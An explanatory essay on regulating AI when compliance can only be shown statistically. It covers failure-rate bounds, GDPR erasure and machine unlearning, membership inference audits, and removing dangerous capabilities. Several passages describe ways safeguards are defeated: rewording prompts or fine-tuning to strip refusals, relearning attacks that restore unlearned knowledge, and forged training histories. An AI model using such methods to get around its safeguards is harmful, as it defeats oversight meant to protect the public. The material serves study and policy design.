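# Writing enforceable AI rules when compliance can only be shown statistically

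## What it means to show compliance statistically

Showing compliance statistically means testing a system a limited number of times and using the number of failures, if any, to estimate how often it could still be breaking a rule. Food inspectors and drug regulators have long worked this way. Lawmakers now need the same method for AI because some of the duties they write for AI models sound absolute, while developers can usually offer only test results as evidence.

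Three such duties come up repeatedly. The first is erasure, as when a patient learns that her medical history was in a model's training data and asks the developer to delete it. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right of this kind, with exceptions. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that lawyers and researchers still dispute how Article 17 applies to a trained model. The second duty is capability removal. For example, a rule might forbid releasing any model that can teach a user to synthesise a toxic molecule. The third is content exclusion. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent.

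### Why nobody can prove the absolute version

Deleting a row from a database removes the record because it was stored in one known place, but a trained model doesn't store its training examples that way. Training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, in response to each example, and nobody can tell afterwards which ones hold a particular patient's history. Bogen and colleagues conclude that there is no clean way to find a single training example in the parameters and remove it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, similarly held that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the model wasn't designed to reproduce it, and that someone may later be able to extract it (EDPB, 2024).

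One way round this is to train a new model without the record (exact unlearning). The record then cannot have influenced the parameters, though the proof of this is only as reliable as the developer's record-keeping. But retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive, and it guarantees nothing about output. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and the model might still draw something very like him, because models generalise beyond their examples. Removing a capability is harder, because a skill that a model has pieced together from many documents does not correspond to any definite list of files to leave out. Cheaper methods alter the existing model so that it resembles a retrained one (approximate unlearning). Some of these come with mathematical proofs, but the guarantee is often probabilistic,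 and nearly all the methods were built for classifiers, not for models that generate text or images.

Randomness is a separate obstacle. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Calculating the exact probability of a harmful answer by listing every possible answer and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>500</sup> different answers of 100 tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) starts from this difficulty and adds that safety training makes a harmful answer very unlikely but rarely brings its probability to exactly zero.

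No one can test a model on every possible request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewriting a query, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Safe answers to one phrasing are therefore weak evidence that the model will answer another phrasing safely.

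### Counting failures

The remaining way to show compliance is to count failures in a sample of trials. A trial is one request, one answer and a verdict on whether the answer broke the rule. The failure rate is the share of all relevant uses, past and future, in which the AI breaks the rule. Nobody observes that rate directly; the tester sees only the share of failures in the sample.

A test can wrongly pass a non-compliant system (a false pass), which harms the public, or wrongly fail a compliant one (a false fail), which harms the developer. Suppose a rule tolerates a failure rate of up to 1%, and the test requires 300 trials without a single failure. A model that fails 1.5% of the time will pass about once in a hundred attempts, but a model that fails only 0.5% of the time, and so complies with the rule, will fail the test 78% of the time. Whoever designs the test has to set a pass mark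 that doesn't put too much of this risk on either side, and decide how to handle developers who retake the test after failing.

The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still consistent with the test result at a stated confidence, usually 95%. When the test finds no failures at all, a short calculation gives it. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

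(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim "below 1%", and 3,000 support "below 0.1%". The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, because the test rules out only rates above it. The true rate may be far lower, even zero.

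Drug regulation already uses this arithmetic. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, regulators require the rule of three when a suspected side effect never appeared in a drug's trials.

A drafter who borrows the rule needs to specify whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided, because "95% confidence" alone could mean either. The figure 3/*n* comes from a one-sided bound, which assigns the whole 5% chance of error to the possibility that the true rate is above the bound. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, 1 − (α/2)<sup>1/*n*</sup>, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence, which gives roughly 3.7/*n*. Under the two-sided version, 300 clean trials support only "below 1.2%", and "below 1%" takes 368 clean trials instead of 299.

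The result also depends on how accurately each answer is judged. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a paper on assessing medical harms, warns readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked when a study reports that "no serious adverse effects were seen". In AI testing, another model often does the checking. Angell and colleagues had a trained judge score each answer from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. If a judge misses half of all failures, *n* trials with no detected failures support an upper bound of about 6/*n* on the failure rate, twice the 3/*n* given by the rule of three.

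### Small rates and large numbers

Even a 0.01% failure rate means 10,000 failures in 100 million requests. For each number of clean trials, the table shows how many failures could still occur, on average, in 100 million requests.

| Clean trials | 95% upper confidence bound | Failures still possible per 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
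| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The claim in the last row, that a model will fail less than once on average over some volume of traffic, is hard to support by counting failures alone, because the tester needs about three times that volume in trials without a failure. Angell and colleagues observe that people query language models billions of times a day, so rare failures will occur. In their example, a model that gets a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produces one harmful output a day on average (though about 37% of days would have none).

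These totals depend on which requests the failure rate was measured on. If the 0.01% was measured on requests for forbidden material, and one request in a thousand is of that kind, then 100 million requests produce about 10 failures, not 10,000. When a rule gives a percentage without specifying which requests it applies to, the estimated number of failures can be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

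### Three kinds of uncertainty

People who say that a test result is "uncertain" may mean quite different things, and more testing does not cure all of them.

Random output is the easiest to deal with. A model may answer the same request safely 9,999 times and harmfully once, and a tester who asks once will almost certainly miss the harmful answer. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly harmful requests to five fairly small open models. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then drew 10,000 random answers. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests on the single answer, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 answers. The best performer, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repeated sampling can reveal such failures, and it can be made more efficient. By sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the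 results, the same team matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Regulators can also use the method of Nazeri and colleagues, which searches the tree of possible answers to a request for harmful ones and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The sum is a lower bound on the model's true failure rate on that request. If the judge classifies those answers correctly, the bound is certain and needs no confidence level. An investigator can therefore sometimes prove that the failure rate is at least a given value, but a developer's claim that the rate does not exceed some limit is still, in practice, statistical.

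Limited sampling creates uncertainty about the requests that the tester did not draw. This uncertainty also shrinks with more trials, but only if they test new requests. Suppose a developer reports 3,000 trials without a failure, made up of 30 requests asked 100 times each. These trials are good evidence about those 30 requests, but they amount to a sample of only 30 from users' requests in general. They cannot rule out that the model consistently fails on nearly one request in ten.

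No confidence bound covers attacks that nobody has tried, because there is no population of future attacks from which to draw a sample. The rule of three assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the requests in use, but an attacker searches for a request that works instead of picking one at random, and may then publish it. Inventing new attacks helps reduce the uncertainty about untried ones, while running another 100,000 trials of the old kind does not. Angell and colleagues use the statistics of extreme values to forecast the worst case over queries their models had not yet seen, but this works for queries similar to those already tested, and a novel attack is by definition not similar.

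The European Union deals with this last kind in words instead of numbers. Its ban on intimate images requires providers to take account of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the recitals extend this to foreseeable ways of bypassing the safeguards without significant technical modification. Providers don't have to prevent attacks that no one could have foreseen, but they must still correct misuse once someone observes or reports it.

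### "Zero tolerance" in food law

Rules with absolute wording have been enforced using small samples before. *Listeria monocytogenes* is a bacterium that grows in refrigerated food and kills roughly one in five people who fall ill with it. *Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Foods* (D'Ambrosio, Schirone and Paparella, 2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration responded to outbreaks in the 1980s with a "zero-tolerance" policy, which treats any detectable presence in ready-to-eat food as a hazard. In practice, this means that inspectors must not find the bacterium in any 25-gram sample (Lijana, *Listeria-related Regulations, FDA & USDA*).

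The European version states its sample size. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2895* (2024), which has applied since 1 July 2026, an inspector tests five units of a food in which the bacterium can grow, and none of the five may show it in 25 grams. A looser limit applies if the producer has demonstrated that levels will stay low throughout the food's shelf life. The amendment also changed the wording to describe more accurately what five samples can establish. Under the old notes, a result was satisfactory if it indicated "the absence of the bacterium"; the new ones require only that the laboratory has not detected it in any of the sample units.

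The International Commission on Microbiological Specifications for Foods (ICMSF, 2021) found that an identical plan in the international food standards gives 95% confidence of rejecting a batch in which 45% of the 25-gram portions are contaminated. The exact formula gives the same figure, since 1 − 0.05<sup>1/5</sup> is 0.45. The rule of three would give 60%, but it is too rough for samples below about 30. A batch with 10% of its portions contaminated passes 59% of the time.

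That calculation assumes very low contamination, about one bacterium in 43 grams, and the test was never meant to be the only safeguard. The international standard also presupposes hygienic production and checks on the factory itself. The result is therefore less alarming than it looks, but it is still far from zero. Codex Alimentarius, which sets those standards, says in its guidelines that no sampling plan can ensure that every item in a batch conforms.

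### Ways of phrasing the rule

Drafters have at least four forms to choose from. They can state a number, such as a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence on a specified test. They can use an adjective, as the EDPB did when it advised that a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is "insignificant". They can impose a process duty, which requires stated steps or reasonable measures whatever the outcome, as the EU does when it asks providers for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against intimate images. Or they can impose strict liability, which makes the developer liable for every forbidden output, regardless of how rare it was or how much care the developer took.

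## Erasing a person's data from a trained model: what can be measured

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can require an organisation to erase their data "without undue delay". This applies if, for example, the organisation no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn the consent on which its use depended, or the use was unlawful. Exceptions include freedom of expression, public health and legal claims. The article doesn't mention trained models, so how it applies to them is disputed.

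### What regulators ask of developers

The text mentions cost only in connection with other organisations. A company that has made the data public must take "reasonable steps", given the cost and the available technology, to tell others who are using it. Under Article 19, the company must also notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company's duty to erase its own copy has no such limit, although it may refuse requests that are plainly unfounded or excessive.

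France's regulator, the CNIL, nevertheless accepts cost as a reason not to retrain a model. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure and correction in AI supply chains, quotes its guidance that retraining is very expensive and that the request "may in principle be rejected". This reasoning relies on proportionality, since the GDPR's recitals balance data protection against other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. Juliussen and colleagues, whom the survey also quotes, argue instead that Article 17 gives a person a legal basis to ask for full retraining, because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. Cheaper methods now have proofs for simple statistical models, but the premise remains largely true of large language models. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether proportionality can limit a legal duty whose text has no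 exception for cost.

The CNIL's guidance offers developers a second ground for refusing requests. It suggests that a developer generally can't identify a particular person within a model's parameters, and Article 12 lets an organisation refuse a request if it demonstrates that it can't identify the person making it. Graßhoff and colleagues call this a dangerous loophole if regulators read it broadly. It also gives developers a reason not to look for people in their models, because a developer who never looks will find it easier to say that they can't be identified.

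The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has been less accommodating. Trade bodies responding to its consultation *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* argued that data in a model isn't personal if the developer cannot tell whom it relates to. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the ICO replied that developers must not assume this unless they can demonstrate that nobody is identifiable (whether a model counts as anonymous depends on the remaining risk of identification). The ICO also wanted developers to design systems so that a specific person's data can be found at every stage, including inside the model.

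In October 2026 the same regulator, now also known as the Information Commission, published its expectations of the companies that build large general-purpose models. As Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, lists them, developers must have a lawful basis for training on personal data, be transparent about it, enable people to exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards "materially reduce risk". Ten developers made or promised changes after two years of scrutiny, as Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reported. But the regulator also acknowledged, in a passage that Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* quotes, that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance, and it is raising the matter with the government. One of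 the problems it accepts as still open is how a person gets their details out of a model already trained on them, according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies. Its documents from 2026 concentrate on what goes into a model. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which draws on five years of supervising AI products, has a chapter on the right to object but none on erasure. In December the regulator announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train on people's private messages, and it reminded users that they can opt out of training. The statement gives no guidance on data that a model has already been trained on.

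In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, describes the practice companies have settled on. Privacy teams delete the person's source data everywhere, exclude it from all future training, and leave existing models alone. Kota argues that an auditor can verify exclusion today, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable enough to base compliance on. Kota also argues that retraining for one person would do little for their privacy, provided that the original training was lawful and evaluation shows the model isn't memorising or leaking data. Kota acknowledges that no enforcement action has tested this position.

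This is a reasonable account of what a company can do cheaply, and exclusion eventually removes the data if the company retires its old models. Its weak point is the proviso about evaluation. Testing can only support a claim that the model leaks below some rate, and the people most at risk are those whose records the model happened to memorise. Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* is stricter, arguing that the major models can't uphold people's rights and that regulators should not permit a technology designed this way for the sake of innovation.

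### Exact and approximate unlearning

If a developer tries to remove the data, the standard for success is the reference model, the model that training without the data would have produced. A developer that prepares in advance can produce such a model, which is called exact unlearning, with less work than retraining from scratch.

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing the training data into shards, with each record in only one shard. The developer trains a separate model on each shard and combines their predictions, for instance by a vote. When a patient asks for erasure, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held her record. The developer also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a copy before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the last copy made before her record was added. In their tests, this method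 was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers, but only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a much harder image task.

The savings shrink as requests accumulate. With 20 shards, one request requires retraining a twentieth of the system. If 60 requests arrive together and fall at random, they will affect about 95% of the shards, and the developer will save little compared with retraining everything. Sharding also works poorly for language models, because much of their ability comes from learning from all the data at once. A group of 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, would probably write worse than a single model and would cost more to run.

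Approximate unlearning alters the finished model instead, which takes much less computation. However, Graßhoff and colleagues report that it may leave residual effects, that no standard way exists to verify the result, and that performance can deteriorate sharply as the developer removes more data. That deterioration could conflict with the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to stay accurate, and nobody yet knows how far a developer may cite it as a reason for refusing to erase data.

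A filter that blocks answers about the patient takes even less work. The model retains whatever it learned about her, so a filter is not unlearning in either sense, and people have repeatedly found ways around such filters. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad's law review article *Forget Me Not?* (2026) recommends filters for everyday safety and exact or provable methods for legally significant requests, because those methods leave a record that an auditor can examine.

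### The mathematical guarantee

Where an approximate method comes with a proof, the usual definition of closeness to the reference model has two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). Training and unlearning both involve randomness, so each can produce many different models with different probabilities. Let *U* be the model that the unlearning procedure produces and *R* a reference model treated in the same way. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set *S* of possible models,

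P(*U* in *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P(*R* in *S*) + δ,

and the same holds with *U* and *R* exchanged. When both parameters are zero, the two are impossible to tell apart.

Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, express guarantees of this kind as a limit on an attacker. Suppose that the attacker receives a model and has to guess whether it's a reference model or one from which the developer tried to remove the patient's record. Let *S* be all the models for which the attacker would guess "removed afterwards". Then P(*U* in *S*) is the attacker's true-positive rate, the chance of detecting a removal that took place, and P(*R* in *S*) is the false-positive rate, the chance of claiming to detect one that did not. The definition becomes:

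true-positive rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = ln 2 (about 0.69) and δ = 0, the factor e<sup>ε</sup> is 2. An attacker who tolerates false alarms 1% of the time can then detect at most 2% of removals, whatever the attack or computing power. Exchanging *U* and *R* gives another limit, which matters when ε is large. The table uses the tighter of the two limits, with δ = 0. Its last column shows how sure an attacker who began at 50% could become that the developer had removed the record after training.

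| ε | Most removals detectable at a 1% false-positive rate | Greatest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.69 | 2% | 67% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

A rule that required "certified unlearning" without setting a value for ε would require almost nothing, because a certificate with ε = 5 is compatible with an attacker who is nearly always right. The rule would also need to limit δ. A procedure that retrained perfectly 999 times in 1,000 and did nothing the other time would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. If a company had a million erasure requests, that procedure could leave a thousand people's data untouched.

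A drafter also has to say which definition the numbers use. Pandey and colleagues argue for a different definition, based on the normal distribution, because it fits the random noise that these methods add. Its parameter is also called ε, but under their definition ε = 0.69 lets an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate detect about 5.1% of removals, compared with 2% under the other definition.

Their own method makes one large correction to the parameters, based on the deleted records, and then adds noise to hide what remains of them. They prove that it meets their definition with high probability and reduces accuracy very little. But the proof is for generalised linear models, a family that includes ordinary regression, and it relies on convexity, a mathematical property that language model training lacks. The number of deletions must also grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number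 of records. A hospital that predicts readmissions with a regression model might be able to offer this guarantee, but a chatbot developer can't yet.

The definition also assumes that the attacker sees only the model produced by unlearning, but many people may still have the old one. Graßhoff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers who could query a model both before and after unlearning became better at working out whose data the developer had removed, and in some cases reconstructed the removed data with high confidence. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this, because attackers get the information by comparing the two models.

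### Testing the model from outside

When no proof is available, auditors use membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training data. It works because a model usually predicts text it was trained on slightly better than other text. The tester measures how well the model predicts the patient's record and checks whether the score is suspiciously good. In the strongest attacks, the tester judges this by training many comparison models, some with the record and some without, and checking which group's scores it more closely resembles.

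Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran such an attack at a scale earlier researchers had avoided because it required so much computation. They trained language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using more than 20 billion tokens of web text for the comparison models. The attack did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. (AUC is the probability that an attack scores a record from the training data higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Many verdicts on individual records were so sensitive to the randomness of training that they were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

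A weak membership inference result may mean that the model retains little about most records, or that the attack misses what the model retains. A developer who reports that membership inference "found nothing" has therefore shown little unless the same attack can find records known to be in the training data. The strong version of the attack is also expensive because it requires training many models, when the developer's aim was to avoid retraining one.

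Comparison with a reference model can reveal failures that a simple search for surviving text would miss. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, applied eight unlearning methods to language models of 7 billion parameters that had learned either the Harry Potter books or a collection of news articles. Most of the methods stopped the models from reciting the text or answering questions about it, to varying degrees. But when the team ran membership inference and compared the scores with those of a retrained model, only one method avoided severe leakage. Some methods had removed too little, while others had gone too far and left the model unnaturally bad at predicting the deleted text, which also tells an attacker that it was once there. The target is therefore a score close to the reference model's, not the lowest possible score. (Failing to find a difference doesn't prove closeness either,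 a mistake that drug regulators learned to avoid.)

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a person who suspects a company ignored her erasure request can't prove it with a membership inference attack, which tests whether particular data was used in training. The result is convincing only if the attack has a low false-positive rate. Measuring that rate would require versions of the model trained without her data, which she doesn't have and can't afford to make. They see two sound alternatives. She can get the model to reproduce her data at length, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, or, if she planted random markers in the data before training, she can test the model for those.

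Planted markers can show, with low error rates, whether a company has deleted users' data. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020), Sommer and colleagues had users add a hidden pattern to some of their data, which taught the model to respond to the pattern in a particular way. If the company deletes the data, the model should stop responding that way. With 5% of users taking part, each marking half their data, 30 test queries were enough to keep the rates of false accusations and missed violations each below one in a thousand. The team used image and text classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Developers can do something similar in language models by inserting random strings called canaries. However, Graßhoff and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on how the tester designs the canaries and prompts, and that only someone who controls the training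 can insert them.

These audits can refute a claimed guarantee but can't confirm one. If an attack reliably detects 10% of removals at a 1% false-positive rate, then (with δ = 0) ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3, and a developer who promised an ε of 0.69 has broken the promise. If the attack detects only 1%, the guarantee may still be false, because a better attack might detect more.

### Why the parameters are not proof

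*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi and colleagues, 2022) argues that even an auditor with full access to a model's parameters and unlimited time could not confirm from them that a person's data had been erased, because different training data can lead to the same model.

A model learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of records, works out how each would change the parameters, and applies the average change. A batch containing the patient's record can therefore have almost the same effect as one without it. Thudi and colleagues searched for such substitutes, step by step, and could write a training history that left out a given record but led to nearly the same parameters as the real one. They call this forging. A dishonest company could leave its model untouched, hand over a forged history and claim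 to have unlearned the record. They concluded that "unlearned" describes how a company made a model and isn't a property of the parameters. An auditor can check only that the company followed a particular procedure, designed to be open to inspection.

Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, gave conditions under which no other batch can produce exactly the same training step. Every step they sampled met these conditions, including ones that the earlier method would have counted as forgeable. They also showed that the small errors in a forged history grow as training continues and produce a visibly different model. An auditor who reruns the training and requires an exact match, not just a near one, could therefore catch the forgery. This makes fraud harder, but the auditor still has to check the company's records and rerun its procedure instead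 of examining the finished model. Rerunning the whole training of a large model would take about as much computation as retraining it, so in practice an auditor would have to select a sample of steps.

If the same parameters might have come from data without the patient, then arguably they reveal nothing about her and there is nothing left to erase. This argument is fair if the law is meant only to prevent disclosure, but weaker if the law is also meant to stop companies benefiting from data they had no right to use. A drafter has to choose between these purposes, because an outcome duty to prevent disclosure calls for tests of what the model reveals, while a process duty to erase calls for inspection of records, preferably ones the company locked before the request arrived.

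### One person's few records

Nearly all the evidence described so far is about averages over many records, but an erasure request concerns one person. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 deleted records, one per person, with an attack that flags 1% of records the model has never seen. If the erasure worked, the attack will flag about 100 of them, give or take 10. If the erasure failed completely for ten people but worked for the rest, and the attack flags all ten, the expected total is about 110. That is well within the normal variation, so the company passes the audit even though ten people's records remain in full.

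The reverse problem arises if every record leaves a faint trace and the attack flags 2% of them. Across 10,000 records, the auditor sees about 200 flags instead of the 100 expected if the erasure had worked, and can be sure that something is wrong. For a patient with only three records, the chance of at least one flag is 3% if the erasure worked and 6% if it didn't, so she learns almost nothing from her own test, whatever the result.

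She has no more records to test, so more testing of the same kind doesn't solve this. Testing each record more closely helps, for instance by giving the model the first half of her discharge letter and measuring the probability it assigns to the second half. Even then, a clean result covers only the prompts the tester tried. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that people who can only query a model from outside may wrongly conclude that it holds nothing about them.

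The law can also make an audit harder. Article 11 of the GDPR says that organisations need not keep or collect extra information merely to identify someone, and Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that an audit could count as doing so. Attacking a model to find one patient's data may also expose other people's. A company that promptly deletes the patient's source records, as the industry practice recommends, no longer has the text it needs to check whether the model retains them. A rule could address this last problem by requiring the test before the deletion, or by letting the person supply the text again.

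### Copies and derived models

A successful erasure changes only one model, but many others may already have been built from it. Developers sell or publish models, and other companies adapt them with their own data, combine them and pass them on. Graßhoff and colleagues call the results "models in the dark" because companies usually know only their immediate suppliers and customers, and the public knows even less. If the original model learned the patient's history, any model built from it may still contain that history.

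A patient who complains to the company whose chatbot she used may therefore be complaining to the wrong company. It may never have held the training data, in which case it can't retrain the model without her record and would have to ask its supplier, which may itself have adapted someone else's model. If she goes to the original developer and it replaces its model, older versions continue to run elsewhere. The duty to notify recipients under Article 19 should close this gap, but it's hard to fulfil when the developer doesn't know who they are, and the exceptions for impossibility and disproportionate effort fit that situation well.

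How much the developer can do depends largely on how it distributed the model. If customers use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can replace it for all of them at once, but can't replace any models that customers trained on the original model's answers. If the developer has published the parameters for download, it can announce a corrected version but can't recall the old one.

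Models that keep learning after release raise the same problem within a single company. Each version builds on the one before it, so a record may have influenced every version since it was added. Erasing it from one version does not change the later ones, so the company would have to remove the record from each version it still uses and test whether each removal worked.

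## Removing a capability: what a test can and cannot show

Some duties concern what a model can do, regardless of whose data it learned from. A capability is anything a model can do, such as explaining how to make a toxic molecule. A developer has removed a capability when the model can't perform the task no matter how anyone asks. Training a model to refuse is weaker than removal, because the model may still be able to do what it refuses to do.

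Developers usually teach a model to refuse requests after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from an enormous body of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately and that later training only makes them usable. Users can often get around a refusal by rewording the request, and anyone who has the model's parameters can remove the refusals with a little further training. Filtering a chatbot's answers doesn't count as removal either under the definition in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025), which limits unlearning to methods that change the parameters.

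A tester can't tell from one answer whether a model is refusing or unable, since "I can't help with that" is consistent with both. The tester has to try to get the model to show the capability, and the result depends on how hard they try.

### What current rules require

The main instruments on advanced AI come close to requiring the removal of a capability, but do not require it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "mitigate" systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread widely through society or the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting that duty. Companies that sign it promise to "ensure the systemic risks stemming from their models are acceptable", but each company writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable. One of the code's recitals encourages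 targeted methods, such as "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act.

The Act's strongest wording applies to a different category, high-risk systems, which include some used in medicine. Providers must ensure the "elimination or reduction" of the risks they identify "as far as technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be acceptable. A provider could meet this requirement by removing a capability or by reducing the risk in another way.

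California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the framework must describe the thresholds a developer uses to judge whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how the developer applies mitigations based on the results. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls this approach disclosure-centred. The law leaves the choice of mitigation largely to the developer.

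Companies had begun writing such frameworks before the law required them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Reaching a threshold has led companies to add protections around a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it activated stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic didn't need to prove that the model had this capability, and it didn't claim to have removed it.

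### Unlearning after training

A developer who wants to remove a capability from a finished model usually starts with two collections of text, one on the unwanted topic and one on everything the model should still know. RMU, a widely used method, changes the model's parameters so that text on the unwanted topic produces scrambled activity inside the model, while other text produces the same activity as before. Gradient ascent, a cruder method, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so the model gets worse at predicting it.

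Researchers usually measure the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered 26% of the biology questions correctly after a standard unlearning method, hardly better than guessing. Three passes of further training on the unwanted topic raised its score to 51%, and in another test, training on 60 examples raised it to 63%. With a method designed to resist relearning, the score stayed at 26% after the three passes but rose to 36% with the 60 examples.

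Further training can restore a removed capability even when the training material is about something else. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) cites several studies in which this brought back unlearned knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, another method that scrambles a finished model's processing of unwanted text, quickly stopped working when they trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that adapts a model to its own documents might therefore restore a dangerous capability by accident.

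### Filtering the training data

The alternative is to remove the relevant text before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering. Their strictest filter discarded every pretraining document with at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the total. A less strict version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept some of the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

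The testers asked the biology questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model saw all four options and chose one. In the cloze format, it never saw the options together, and the testers measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately. The table gives results for the strictest filter.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
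| Biology questions, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

The filtered model shows no sign of the knowledge on the cloze test, but it shows some when the answer options are included. If a model guesses at random whenever it lacks the answer, a score of 35.4% means that it had the answer to about 14% of the questions, compared with 24% for the unfiltered model. By that measure, the filter removed less than half of the knowledge. Some of what remains may be test-taking skill. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark, and although the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, subtler clues may have survived. If a rule required a score below 30% without specifying the test format, this model would pass on the cloze test and fail on the multiple-choice test.

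The team then trained the models further on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted topic. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining, and training on Wikipedia left their scores unchanged. But the filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might provide. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using such passages. No combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied documents.

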